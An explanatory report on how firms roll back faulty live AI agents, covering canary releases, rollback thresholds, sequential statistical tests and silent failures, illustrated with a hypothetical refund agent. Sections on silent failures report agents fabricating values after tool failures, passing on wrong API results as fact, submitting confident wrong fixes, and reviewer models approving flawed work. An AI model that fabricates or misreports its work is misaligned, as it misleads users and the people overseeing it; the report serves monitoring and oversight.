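# Automatic and human-judged rollback of live enterprise AI agents

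## What does it mean to roll back a live AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions. An agent handling a refund, for example, can look up the order, check it against the shop's policy and send the money. Firms use agents with real customers and real records in customer service, software development and back-office work. Sooner or later a version of an agent turns out to be faulty, and the firm has to roll it back, which means taking it out of service in whole or in part. Some firms start a rollback automatically when a measurement crosses a limit fixed in advance (a hard threshold). Others leave the decision to whoever is on call, and many combine the two approaches.

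A faulty agent is more urgent to fix than a faulty chatbot because its mistakes have side effects. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a minor error early in a chain of steps can grow into a high-impact action. It counts rollback hooks and human takeover channels among an agent's core components.

A hypothetical retailer has a refund agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, applies the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the conversation to an employee. In 4% of conversations, it pays a refund that the policy does not allow or refuses one that the customer is due. The retailer accepts these errors, which come to 400 on an ordinary day, so the decision to roll back a new version depends on whether it is worse than the old one by enough to matter.

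### What counts as a version

The retailer would roll back a bundle of components. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance for firms that deploy agents, lists six: a model, written instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, and the protocols through which the agent reaches tools and other agents. This list is from version 1.0, published in January; IMDA published version 1.5 in May. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper with a simulation but no trial on a real agent, also includes the governance limits. An agent version is therefore everything that shapes the agent's behaviour: model, prompt, tools, permissions, retrieval data (the documents in which the agent looks things up) and settings. Changing any of these makes a new version.

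So a one-line edit to the prompt is a release. Habits from ordinary software make this easy to miss. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that changes an application in a way outsiders can see. Read literally, that would exclude a prompt edit, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing its code. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists as an anti-pattern teams treating prompt changes as low-risk because no code is involved, and so skipping the tests and the staged rollout.

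Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rolled back a prompt change that had passed its internal tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of testing had shown no regression. The instruction told the agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 unless the task required more. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one by one and measured the effect on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They took the instruction out on 20 April. Two other faults that spring were also outside the model itself: a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, and a caching bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning.

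### Pause, restrict, revert, withdraw

Pausing an agent stops it temporarily. For the retailer, this means that 10,000 conversations a day go to employees or into a queue until someone has looked into the fault. Restricting an agent removes some of its powers or some of its traffic. Reverting it restores an earlier version, and withdrawing it ends the service.

Restricting the agent, usually to read-only access, is often the sensible first step. IMDA distinguishes agents that can only retrieve information from agents that can change it, and advises human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. A read-only refund agent can still find the order, explain the policy and draft a decision, while an employee sends the money. Changing a permission immediately stops the most costly kind of error, and most customers still get an answer. The team can do this before it knows which part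 of the bundle is at fault, which it usually doesn't know in the first half-hour of an incident. However, a read-only agent can still wrongly tell a customer that no refund is due. A milder restriction would let the agent keep issuing small refunds but require approval above a set amount.

AWS recommends rolling back to a baseline that the team has marked as known-good. It advises against simply taking the previous version, because the team may have shipped it an hour ago and never seen it run stably. AWS also recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter and aiming to restore the baseline in under five minutes, though it offers no measurements of how often firms meet that target.

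Rolling back some agents takes more than switching the prompt. If the new version has written to the agent's persistent memory, Lonkar notes, the team may have to restore a snapshot of that memory, along with the matching versions of tools and interfaces. The team also has to deal with tasks in progress. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes how Anthropic updated a research agent with long-running tasks. It ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic over gradually, so that the update did not interrupt tasks. A retailer that reverts at noon must likewise decide whether conversations already open should finish on the version being withdrawn. Reverting also does not undo actions the agent has already taken, so the retailer would have to recover any refunds paid in error separately.

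Withdrawal is the rarest form. IMDA mentions termination, with a fallback solution, for catastrophic malfunction or compromise.

### From signal to resumption

There are five steps from the first sign of trouble to the return to normal work: signal, detection, decision, action and resumption. A signal is any measurement or report that might point to a fault, such as a jump in the average refund or a customer complaint. Detection is the finding, based on the signal, that something is probably wrong. The decision is whether to roll back and in which form, and the action carries it out. At resumption, the agent gets its powers or its traffic back. The trigger is the event or judgment that starts the rollback.

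Either software or a person can take any of these steps. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central service at Google that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's systems every day. The service compares measurements from the changed part of a system with those from an unchanged part and returns pass or fail. It never changes the running system itself; a separate rollout tool continues the rollout, reverses it or alerts a human. The designers deliberately left out a confidence score because the rollout tool would have needed its own logic to decide how bad a score must be before acting.

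Firms differ most in who takes the three middle steps, and the usual combinations come down to four.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Action | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Software | Hard threshold | Software | Average refund crosses a limit; all traffic goes back to the old version |
| Automatic with override | Software | Hard threshold, which a person can overrule | Software | The refund tool switches off at once; the person on call can switch it back on |
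| Alert, then human decision | Software | Person on call | Person, or a script that the person starts | An alarm wakes an engineer, who reads some conversations and chooses |
| Purely human | Person | Person | Person | An employee notices odd refunds and a manager stops the agent |

Fully automatic rollback is older than agents built on language models. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits the company IMVU with pioneering it. IMVU's "cluster immune system" monitored business metrics and rolled back a release when they fell by a statistically significant amount. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* proposes the same for agents, with an alarm on a quality threshold triggering the rollback without human approval. Amazon's page on versioning also allows a person to approve the rollback.

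Under IMDA's approach, low-priority alerts would wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may halt the agent until a human reviewer has assessed it. Software therefore makes the urgent decision to halt, and a person later judges whether the halt was right. The Claude Code episode is at the human-judged end of the table. Users reported faults that neither internal use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced at first. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March and had resolved all three faults by 20 April.

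A firm can also use different arrangements for different forms of rollback. The retailer might let software remove the refund tool, have it ask the person on call before a revert, and leave withdrawal to management. This makes some sense, because wrongly ending the service does far more harm than wrongly removing a tool, which gives employees an hour of extra work.

Resuming after a rollback requires new evidence. Under Lonkar's rule, a repaired version is a new candidate, and the team has to test it on a fresh sample because the results that guided the repair cannot also confirm it. Davidovič and Beyer point out a risk in repeatedly retrying a failed change. Google's analysis service learns what normal behaviour looks like from past rollouts, so if engineers keep retrying a change that it has failed, it eventually classifies the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it.

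### Canary releases

The damage from a bad version depends largely on how many customers encounter it before anyone reacts. The standard way to limit that number comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The part of the service that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The name comes from coal mining. In 1913, the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed that miners carry caged canaries, which succumb to dangerous gas sooner than people because they are smaller and breathe faster.

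Google gives the example of a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. This protects users but makes the fault nearly invisible on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to plot each version separately. They also have to compare the versions over the same hours. Comparing the old version's results from last week with the new version's results from this week would mix the effect of the change with everything else that happened in between, such as the end of a retailer's Christmas season.

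AWS recommends starting a new agent version on 5 to 10% of traffic. Suppose the retailer gives its new version (the canary) 10%, or 1,000 conversations a day, and the old version (the control) handles the other 9,000. If both make wrong decisions in 4% of conversations, the canary will make about 40 a day and the control about 360. If the canary's error rate is 8%, it will make about 80, and the retailer's total will rise from 400 to 440, or from 4.0% to 4.4% of all conversations. Someone watching only the total probably won't notice that increase. If the new version handled every conversation, the total would be 800.

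Besides limiting a canary's share of traffic, Lonkar lists limits on the customers exposed, the tools enabled and the number of tool calls allowed. He argues that a small share of live traffic may be the wrong test altogether for an agent that changes records. Safer options are a shadow mode, in which the new version works on real requests but its actions have no effect, or a canary in which a person approves each action. He also asks that every canary have an explicit stop condition and that someone have explicit authority to stop it. People inside firms disagree about who should hold that authority when the agent earns money.

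Canaries work less well for agents than for web servers, partly because agents' output varies. IMDA calls agent behaviour "inherently stochastic", and Ge and colleagues observe that an agent's path through a task can differ from run to run. An unchanged version may answer the same refund request correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. One bad conversation is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and the retailer's canary might make 35 wrong decisions on Monday and 45 on Tuesday by chance alone. According to *Canary Release*, a canary should finish in minutes or hours, but a statistically significant comparison of two variants can take days.

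The other difference is that an agent's errors read as fluent answers. A failing web server returns an error code, which is what Google's example counts. When the refund agent misreads the policy, it sends the customer a polite, confident message, the payment system reports success, and every technical indicator stays normal (a silent failure). Ge and colleagues report a case of this from Anthropic's research agent. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the team could not tell why until it added detailed tracing of each step. The retailer's canary also has this weakness, because a person or another language model has to grade the conversations before anyone can see that there were 80 wrong decisions instead of the expected 40.

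## Which measurements can trip an automatic rollback, and how are the thresholds set?

Software can trigger a rollback only on something it can count. The refund agent's logs record failed tool calls, response times, money spent and breaches of written rules, but wrong refund decisions can be counted only after grading. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) describes a rollback system for ordinary machine-learning models that handles these two kinds of measurement on separate schedules. The system reacts at once to a corrupted input feed, but its accuracy figures always lag by the time the correct answers take to arrive. For an agent, too, the most important measurement, whether its decisions are right, is slow to arrive, and the faster ones are mostly crude.

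### Errors, latency and malformed output

The error rate is the number of failed operations divided by the number attempted. *Automate rollback procedures*, a Microsoft training unit for developers, counts as failures any exceptions while a tool runs, timeouts while waiting for the model, and invalid output. The error rate is the fastest of the signals because errors appear within seconds. It depends on whether failures are counted per call or per conversation. If the order database times out and the agent's second attempt works, the timeout counts as a failure only in the per-call rate. A refund for the wrong order doesn't count as an error, because the payment tool worked.

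Latency is the time between the customer's message and the reply. Microsoft recommends tracking P95, the time within which 95% of responses arrive, because an average can hide a slow minority. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the same problem at Netflix, where two versions can have the same average delay between pressing play and the start of a film while one produces many more very long waits. P95 is unreliable on a small canary because, among the 42 conversations that the retailer's canary handles in an hour, it depends on the slowest two or three. Latency can also improve when the agent gets worse, for example when it replies faster because it skips looking up the refund policy.

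Malformed output matters when other software reads what the agent writes. The refund agent might send each decision to the payment system as a record with an order number and an amount. A validator can check every record against the required structure (the schema). This takes little computation and gives results within minutes, but it can miss a wrong amount in a correctly formed record. Small prompt edits can change how often output is malformed. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions to a prompt changed how reliably the model kept to a strict format and how well it followed instructions, in different directions.

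### Cost per task

Cost should be one of the rollback signals because agents get stuck in loops, retrying a failed tool call and adding to the bill with each attempt. Suppliers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so a conversation costs the number of tokens times their price, plus any charges for tools. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. A retry loop at a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before an operator notices. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to an open-source agent, spending can exceed a budget by several orders of magnitude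 within hours or even minutes.

A cost limit has to allow for ordinary variation, which is large. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same coding tasks and finds that the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, with a wider spread on expensive tasks. A cap at twice the usual cost would therefore interrupt a lot of healthy work. The retailer could cap a single conversation at perhaps ten times the usual cost, which would still stop an agent stuck in a loop early, and watch the canary's average cost for smaller increases.

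Most cost alerts come after the money has been spent. Khan instead proposes reserving a cautious estimate of its cost before each call to the model, and refusing the call if the total would exceed the cap. With one agent, a four-line counter prevented any overrun in 30 runs. When several sub-agents drew on one budget at the same time, an unprotected counter allowed overruns in all 30 runs, while a counter that made them take turns allowed none. The default estimate reserves four to six times the real cost. The method is also weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because suppliers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover.

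Low cost proves little about quality. A version that refuses every refund in its first message would be the cheapest the retailer ever ran.

### Tool use and breaches of policy

An agent can misuse its tools without causing an error. To catch this, a firm counts how often the agent calls each tool and compares the distribution with the old version's. If the old version called the payment tool in 50% of conversations and the new one does so in 65%, about three hours of the retailer's canary traffic would be enough to make the difference hard to attribute to chance. Qi and colleagues include an abnormal distribution of tool calls among the triggers for a rollback. The distribution also shifts for harmless reasons, such as a product recall that leads thousands of customers to request refunds. And it doesn't reveal when an agent pays the usual number of refunds to the wrong people.

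A firm can catch some improper refunds by writing part of its refund policy as code. Before each payment, the code checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the return period is still open, and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. If a check fails, the code can block the payment and count the attempt. This covers only the rules someone has written as code, and a condition such as "the item arrived damaged" is hard to code.

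Some breaches should stop the agent the first time they happen, such as showing a customer another customer's address and order history, issuing a refund larger than the order, or successfully using a forbidden tool. A slow reply or a failed database call is harmless on its own, so the firm has to judge those by their rate.

How well a single-event trigger works depends almost entirely on its detector. A leak detector that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would stop the retailer's agent once a day on average. It makes sense to reserve automatic stops for checks that are almost never wrong, such as comparing the customer number on the order with the one on the login. A less precise check, such as a scan for text that looks like an address, can alert a person instead. If the data leaked through a tool that both versions use, the old version will leak too, so the retailer has to pause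 the agent or remove the tool rather than revert.

### Quality scores

A quality score comes from a model judge, a language model that grades a sample of another model's conversations against written criteria. The firm tracks the average score. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes one such service, which samples and scores live records of agents' work and includes 13 ready-made evaluators. Of the signals here, the quality score is the most direct evidence of whether the refund decision was right.

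Sampling slows detection. Suppose the judge grades one in ten of the canary's conversations, or 100 a day. It would find about four wrong decisions a day at the old 4% rate and about eight if the rate had doubled. But a version still at 4% would also reach eight or more on roughly one day in twenty by chance. Grading every conversation would speed up detection but cost ten times as much.

A lower score can also mean that the judge has changed, since the judge is a model that its supplier may update without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of conversations that humans have already labelled. The agent cannot affect those conversations, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. Judges make other mistakes too,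 and firms that run customer-service agents usually watch escalation rates and customer satisfaction alongside the scores.

### The thresholds that vendors publish

Few firms publish the limits they use. Microsoft's training material gives a set for agents:

| Trigger | Typical threshold | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in evaluation score | More than 5% | 4–6 hours |
| Error rate | More than twice the baseline | 5 minutes |
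| Latency | P95 above 150% of the service's target | 10 minutes |
| Malformed output | More than 1% of responses | 15 minutes |

These limits are Microsoft's suggestions to its cloud customers. Microsoft offers no data on how many faults each limit catches or how often it trips when there is no fault, so the limits can't be taken as measured optima. When a trigger fires, Microsoft's example workflow restores the earlier version without human approval, then notifies the on-call team. If other agents depend on the faulty one and came out in the same release, Microsoft advises rolling them back too. The workflow treats the previously active version as the stable one, a shortcut AWS warns against.

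AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* explains how automatic rollback works in SageMaker, the AWS service for hosting machine-learning models, but leaves most of the thresholds to the customer. The customer attaches alarms to a deployment, and if any alarm trips during the monitoring period, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old version. One sample alarm averages the error rate over ten-minute periods and checks the two most recent. Another limits average latency to 100 milliseconds, which suits a small classifier but would trigger a rollback for any agent that needs several seconds to find an order and write a reply.

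Whether an alarm goes off also depends on settings other than its limit. The sample error alarm combines errors from the old and new versions, so errors from the old one can end the deployment of the new one. Both samples treat missing data as healthy, so the alarm would not go off if a new version stopped reporting its measurements altogether.

For agents, AWS advises starting with limits close to current performance and tightening them as the agent builds up a record. Limits that are too loose let bad versions through, but limits that are too tight block legitimate improvements. Lonkar wants the criteria fixed before the canary starts, which keeps a team from loosening them after seeing the results.

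### Fixed limits, past baselines and side-by-side comparison

Microsoft's table uses both absolute and relative thresholds. The 1% limit on malformed output is absolute, as is the latency limit, which is based on a target the firm has chosen. Absolute limits work when a firm knows what it can tolerate. The limits on errors and evaluation scores are relative to a past baseline, which helps when a signal has no natural acceptable level.

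Comparing a new version with a past baseline can cause a needless rollback when conditions change. Suppose a problem at the retailer's payment provider raises tool errors from 2% to 6% for everybody. A limit of twice the baseline rolls back the new version, but its customers get the same errors from the old one, and the team looks for a fault in a prompt that was fine. Comparing the canary with its control avoids this because both show 6%. If the retailer assigns customers to the versions at random, a recall or a holiday changes the mix of requests equally for both, so only the version differs.

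AWS's *A/B testing* describes a service for such comparisons. It splits live traffic between two versions of an agent, keeps each session on one version, and scores each session when it finishes. For each measure, it calculates the difference between the versions, a confidence interval and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good. It flags p-values below 0.05. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) announced the service's general availability in June.

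The side-by-side comparison cannot detect a fault that both versions share. On the bad afternoon, it would correctly leave the new version running while 6% of tool calls kept failing. The retailer therefore also needs an absolute limit on failures across the whole service. Exceeding that limit should preferably alert someone or pause payments, since a revert would not help.

Waiting for a comparison also has a downside. Sadeghian and colleagues treat the canary's length and the rollback margin as quantities to test, though much engineering practice treats them as settled. They ran their system on 13 data streams and scored it by correct predictions minus a penalty for interventions. When the penalty for retraining a model was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and rollback with it, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Their models only predicted labels,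 and every mistake counted equally, so the result is weak evidence for dropping the canary from an agent that pays out money, but it is a reason to avoid copying a canary's length from someone else's handbook.

### What five minutes of traffic can show

Microsoft's fastest trigger amounts to a rule such as "above twice the baseline for five minutes". The retailer's canary handles 1,000 conversations a day, or about 3.5 every five minutes. If a healthy version has a tool error in 2% of conversations, the limit is 4%. One error among three or four conversations is a rate of at least 25%, and a single error exceeds the limit in any window of fewer than 25 conversations.

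The expected number of errors in a window is 3.5 × 0.02, or about 0.07, and the probability of at least one is just under 7%. A day has 288 such windows, so the rule would roll back a healthy version about 19 times a day.

Longer windows help, but more slowly than one might expect. The figures below assume even traffic and independent errors.

| Window | Canary conversations | Errors needed to trip | Trips with nothing wrong | Chance of tripping per window if errors triple to 6% |
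|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 | 1 | 19 a day | 19% |
| 1 hour | 42 | 2 | 5 a day | About 70% |
| 6 hours | 250 | 11 | 1 in 20 days | Nearly 90% |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 41 | Almost never | Over 99% |

More traffic does not necessarily fix the five-minute rule either. If the new version took all 10,000 conversations a day, each window would hold about 35, and two errors would exceed the limit. Chance alone would cause this more than 40 times a day.

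A common way to reduce needless trips is to require two bad windows in a row, much as AWS's sample alarm uses two periods. For the canary, this cuts needless trips from 19 a day to a little over one, but it also delays warranted ones. If errors triple, the average wait for a trip rises from under half an hour to nearly three hours.

Larger companies can send a smaller share of their traffic to a canary. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% to a new version, which for the retailer could mean as few as 100 conversations a day. The protocol in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suits the retailer better, with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Two days at 10% give the canary 2,000 conversations. If the retailer grades all of them, a doubling of wrong decisions will be obvious. A test at the standard 5% significance level would still miss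 a rise from 4% to 5% about four times in ten, though on full traffic that rise would mean 100 more wrong decisions every day.

### Looking too often

An engineer who has to wait two days for a result will check it early, which raises the false alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the engineer runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. If she runs it at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in and stops at the first significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises to about 19%. It would be 40% if the ten tests used entirely separate data, but each test reuses most of the data from the one before.

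Automatic monitoring tests the data far more than ten times. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard test at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 runs, and another did so in 57. Lindon's team had seen developers at Netflix manually rerunning tests designed to be run once, hoping to catch a fault early. Li finds that people who monitor language models do this too. Rerunning a 5% test on a rolling window at each new observation gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

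Watching many signals raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way. If any one of seven independent alarms can start a rollback, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm during the canary, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of alarms, but each alarm then reacts more slowly.

### Sequential tests

Sequential tests can check the data after every observation while keeping the total probability of a false alarm under a fixed limit. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains the idea as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

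The retailer can start with an imaginary $1 and bet, conversation by conversation, that the canary's rate of wrong decisions is 8% and not the usual 4%. Each wrong decision multiplies the money by 8/4, or 2. Each right decision multiplies it by 92/96, or about 0.958. If the true rate is still 4%, the bet is exactly fair:

0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × (92/96) = 1

Jean Ville published a theorem in 1939 showing that if a bettor starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, the probability of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, however long the betting goes on. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this result to set the alarm threshold for a deployed model. With α at 5%, the retailer rolls back when the $1 has become $20. It can check after every conversation indefinitely, and the chance of ever rolling back a healthy version is still at most 5%.

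If the true rate is 8%, the money grows by about 1.6% per conversation and typically reaches $20 after about 185 conversations. If someone grades every conversation, the canary will have run for four to five hours by then and made around 15 wrong decisions.

The test's weak point is the choice of bet. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 55% but the bet is designed for 80%, and the test loses its power to detect that anything is wrong. The same would happen to the retailer if the true rate were 5%. Over a long run, a bet designed for 8% would then typically shrink the money by about 0.6% per conversation, and the alarm would probably never go off, even though the new version is worse by a quarter. To detect such a rise, the retailer has to place a more modest bet and wait longer.

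Netflix uses a more general test, which needs no guess about the size of the fault. Lindon and colleagues draw an uncertainty band around the whole distribution of a measurement for each version. The bands narrow as data arrive and remain valid at every moment. If the bands stop overlapping at any point in the distribution, the test detects a difference. If they become narrow enough to rule out any difference the developers care about, the canary passes and can end. In one canary, the test detected a rise in start-up delay after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented films from starting on several kinds of device. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. In the simulation with identical versions, the sequential test gave no false alarms in 100 runs.

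Those speeds depend on Netflix's volume of traffic and come from two selected cases. With the retailer's numbers in the paper's formula and a 5% limit on false alarms, it would take about 9,000 canary conversations, or nine days, to establish that wrong decisions had doubled from 4% to 8%. The test needs more data because it must handle any change in any distribution. A yes-or-no outcome such as a wrong refund calls for a test built for counts, which the paper suggests as an alternative where events are rare. AWS states that customers can check the results of its A/B tests at any time without affecting their validity, which is a property of sequential tests. Its documentation does not name the method, so customers cannot tell how much data it will need.

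The bet also has to change once the new version takes all the traffic. During a canary, the retailer knows that a fault would have begun at the release. Afterwards, a fault can begin on any day, for instance when the supplier updates a model. By then, a bettor who started months earlier has lost nearly all the money on healthy conversations and needs a long time to win it back. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* therefore replaces the single bet with a detector designed for an unknown starting date. The firm judges such a detector by the average time between false alarms when nothing is wrong and the average delay before it detects a real change. Any threshold that lengthens the first also lengthens the second.

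## Which agent failures set off no alarm?

In a silent failure, the result is wrong but errors, latency, cost and format all look normal, so tests on these measures could run for months without raising an alarm. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a coat she returned before the deadline, and the refund agent misreads the date and refuses. The order lookup returns status code 200, which means only that the server processed the request, and the reply arrives in a normal four seconds.

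The fault may lie outside the model. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in a gateway, the software that routes requests to several model suppliers. Two processes handled messages from the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added its turn and wrote the history back, so the second write erased the turn added by the first. Every request returned status 200 with normal latency. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because a separate test of the model's consistency over a conversation showed unexplained drops. In a refund conversation, such a fault might erase the customer's message that the coat arrived torn.

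### Bad tool results and invented ones

An agent usually treats what its tools return as true. Many tools are APIs, interfaces through which one program requests data from another, and some APIs ignore any part of a request they don't recognize. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a normal-looking result for at least one mistake, and one count came back 691 times too large. *SilentProbe* (2026) uses the term "silent drop" for cases where an API discards a filter and returns a larger but plausible set of results. At the retailer, the agent might ask for a customer's deliveries in the last 30 days, receive every order since she opened her account, and refund a coat from three years ago.

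Dip and colleagues tested what agents do with such results by building a catalogue of 400 records and making its API return wrong counts with a normal status code. Agents running on seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 89.4%. Because the researchers introduced the faults themselves, the figures measure how often a fault reaches the answer, not how often APIs fail in ordinary use.

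An agent can also make up a value when a tool returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this in 16 domains with eight types of failure. The most important factor was whether the tool signalled that it had failed. None of the nine agent frameworks in the accompanying audit specified what the model should do in that case. Adding an instruction cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. The instruction also made the agent output a flag that monitoring software can count, which would turn some silent failures into ordinary errors.

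### Error messages that become stories

Language models write fluent text about any input, including error messages. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that collects notes and sends its owner a digest. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and a script saved the resulting "HTTP Error 400" messages in the file meant for the notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No check failed, and the system delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Wu's most important repair was a single redirection operator that kept error messages out of the data.

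In another incident, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change the computer's security settings. A refund agent could make a similar mistake if it received an error page from a delivery company. It could tell the customer that the carrier had reported a delay and that her refund would arrive next week.

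### Confident wrong solutions

Sometimes every tool works but the agent misunderstands the task. Coding agents show this clearly because a project's tests can check the result. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from five open-source projects.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed the tests | Bugs with five submitted fixes, all wrong |
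|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

A firm that monitored completed tasks would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last. Watching for inconsistency would not help much either, since the model misread a bug the same way five times and produced five closely similar wrong fixes. Similarly, a retailer that ran every refund decision twice and looked for disagreement would miss any rule that the agent consistently misreads.

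Another 750 runs, bringing the total to 1,750, tested whether instructing agents to take an extra step before their first edit would help. GPT-5's pass rate was 44.4% without the extra step, 46.0% when it was asked to state its understanding of the bug, and 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test. Eight of the 50 bugs went unsolved in every run, so some of the apparent failures may come from faulty tests.

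A fix can pass its tests and still be insecure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on 150 security tasks and collected 1,030 usable traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In 252 of them, the code passed the available functional checks but a security scan flagged a concern. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. In nearly half, the agent had left out a protection that the task required, and in 31% it had added a new weakness while making the repair.

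Several of the frameworks include a reviewer, a second model that approves the work. Of the 115 confirmed failures from frameworks with several agents, 87 fit a pattern in which a reviewer approved the flawed work. The sample excludes flaws that reviewers caught, so these figures don't show how often reviewers miss flaws. Bai's team also chose tasks to find as many kinds of failure as possible and used only GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so 170 in 1,030 is a poor guide to how common such flaws are today.

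### Who notices, and how late

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest record of who finds faults in generative AI. It compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in the company's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
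|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Mean time to mitigation, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors therefore missed more incidents and raised more false alarms for generative AI services than for other services. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to how new the services were. Nearly half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Of people's reports of generative AI incidents, 6.6% were false, a lower rate than the monitors had.

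Most of these incidents were easy to notice. Among the severe ones that Chen's team studied in depth, half involved degraded performance and over a third involved a failed deployment. In 14.5%, the service ran without errors but returned invalid output, and the reports often came from users. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the severe incidents by rollback. The study covers cloud services in the years when GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared, but not firms' own agents, and monitoring may have improved since February 2024.

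Wu's study is much smaller but covers an agent in daily use, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on the system's configuration and behavior. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

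In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system was blocking access to the disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. In addition, 67 of the checks meant to raise alarms had been running empty code for months and reporting success. Wu found them by causing the fault that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing that nothing happened. A firm can test its own rollback triggers in the same way.

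Wu then reviewed 15 of the incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, while those added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. These figures come from only one personal system, with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent annotators, and the assistant also drafted the paper. Wu selected the incidents for being silent, which by itself explains why unit tests caught almost none. Any failure that was still silent in June is missing from the count.

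### People reading samples

Wu's own remedy was to spend 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and this continued to find more than the automated checks did. A retailer has more to read. If a fault affects a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

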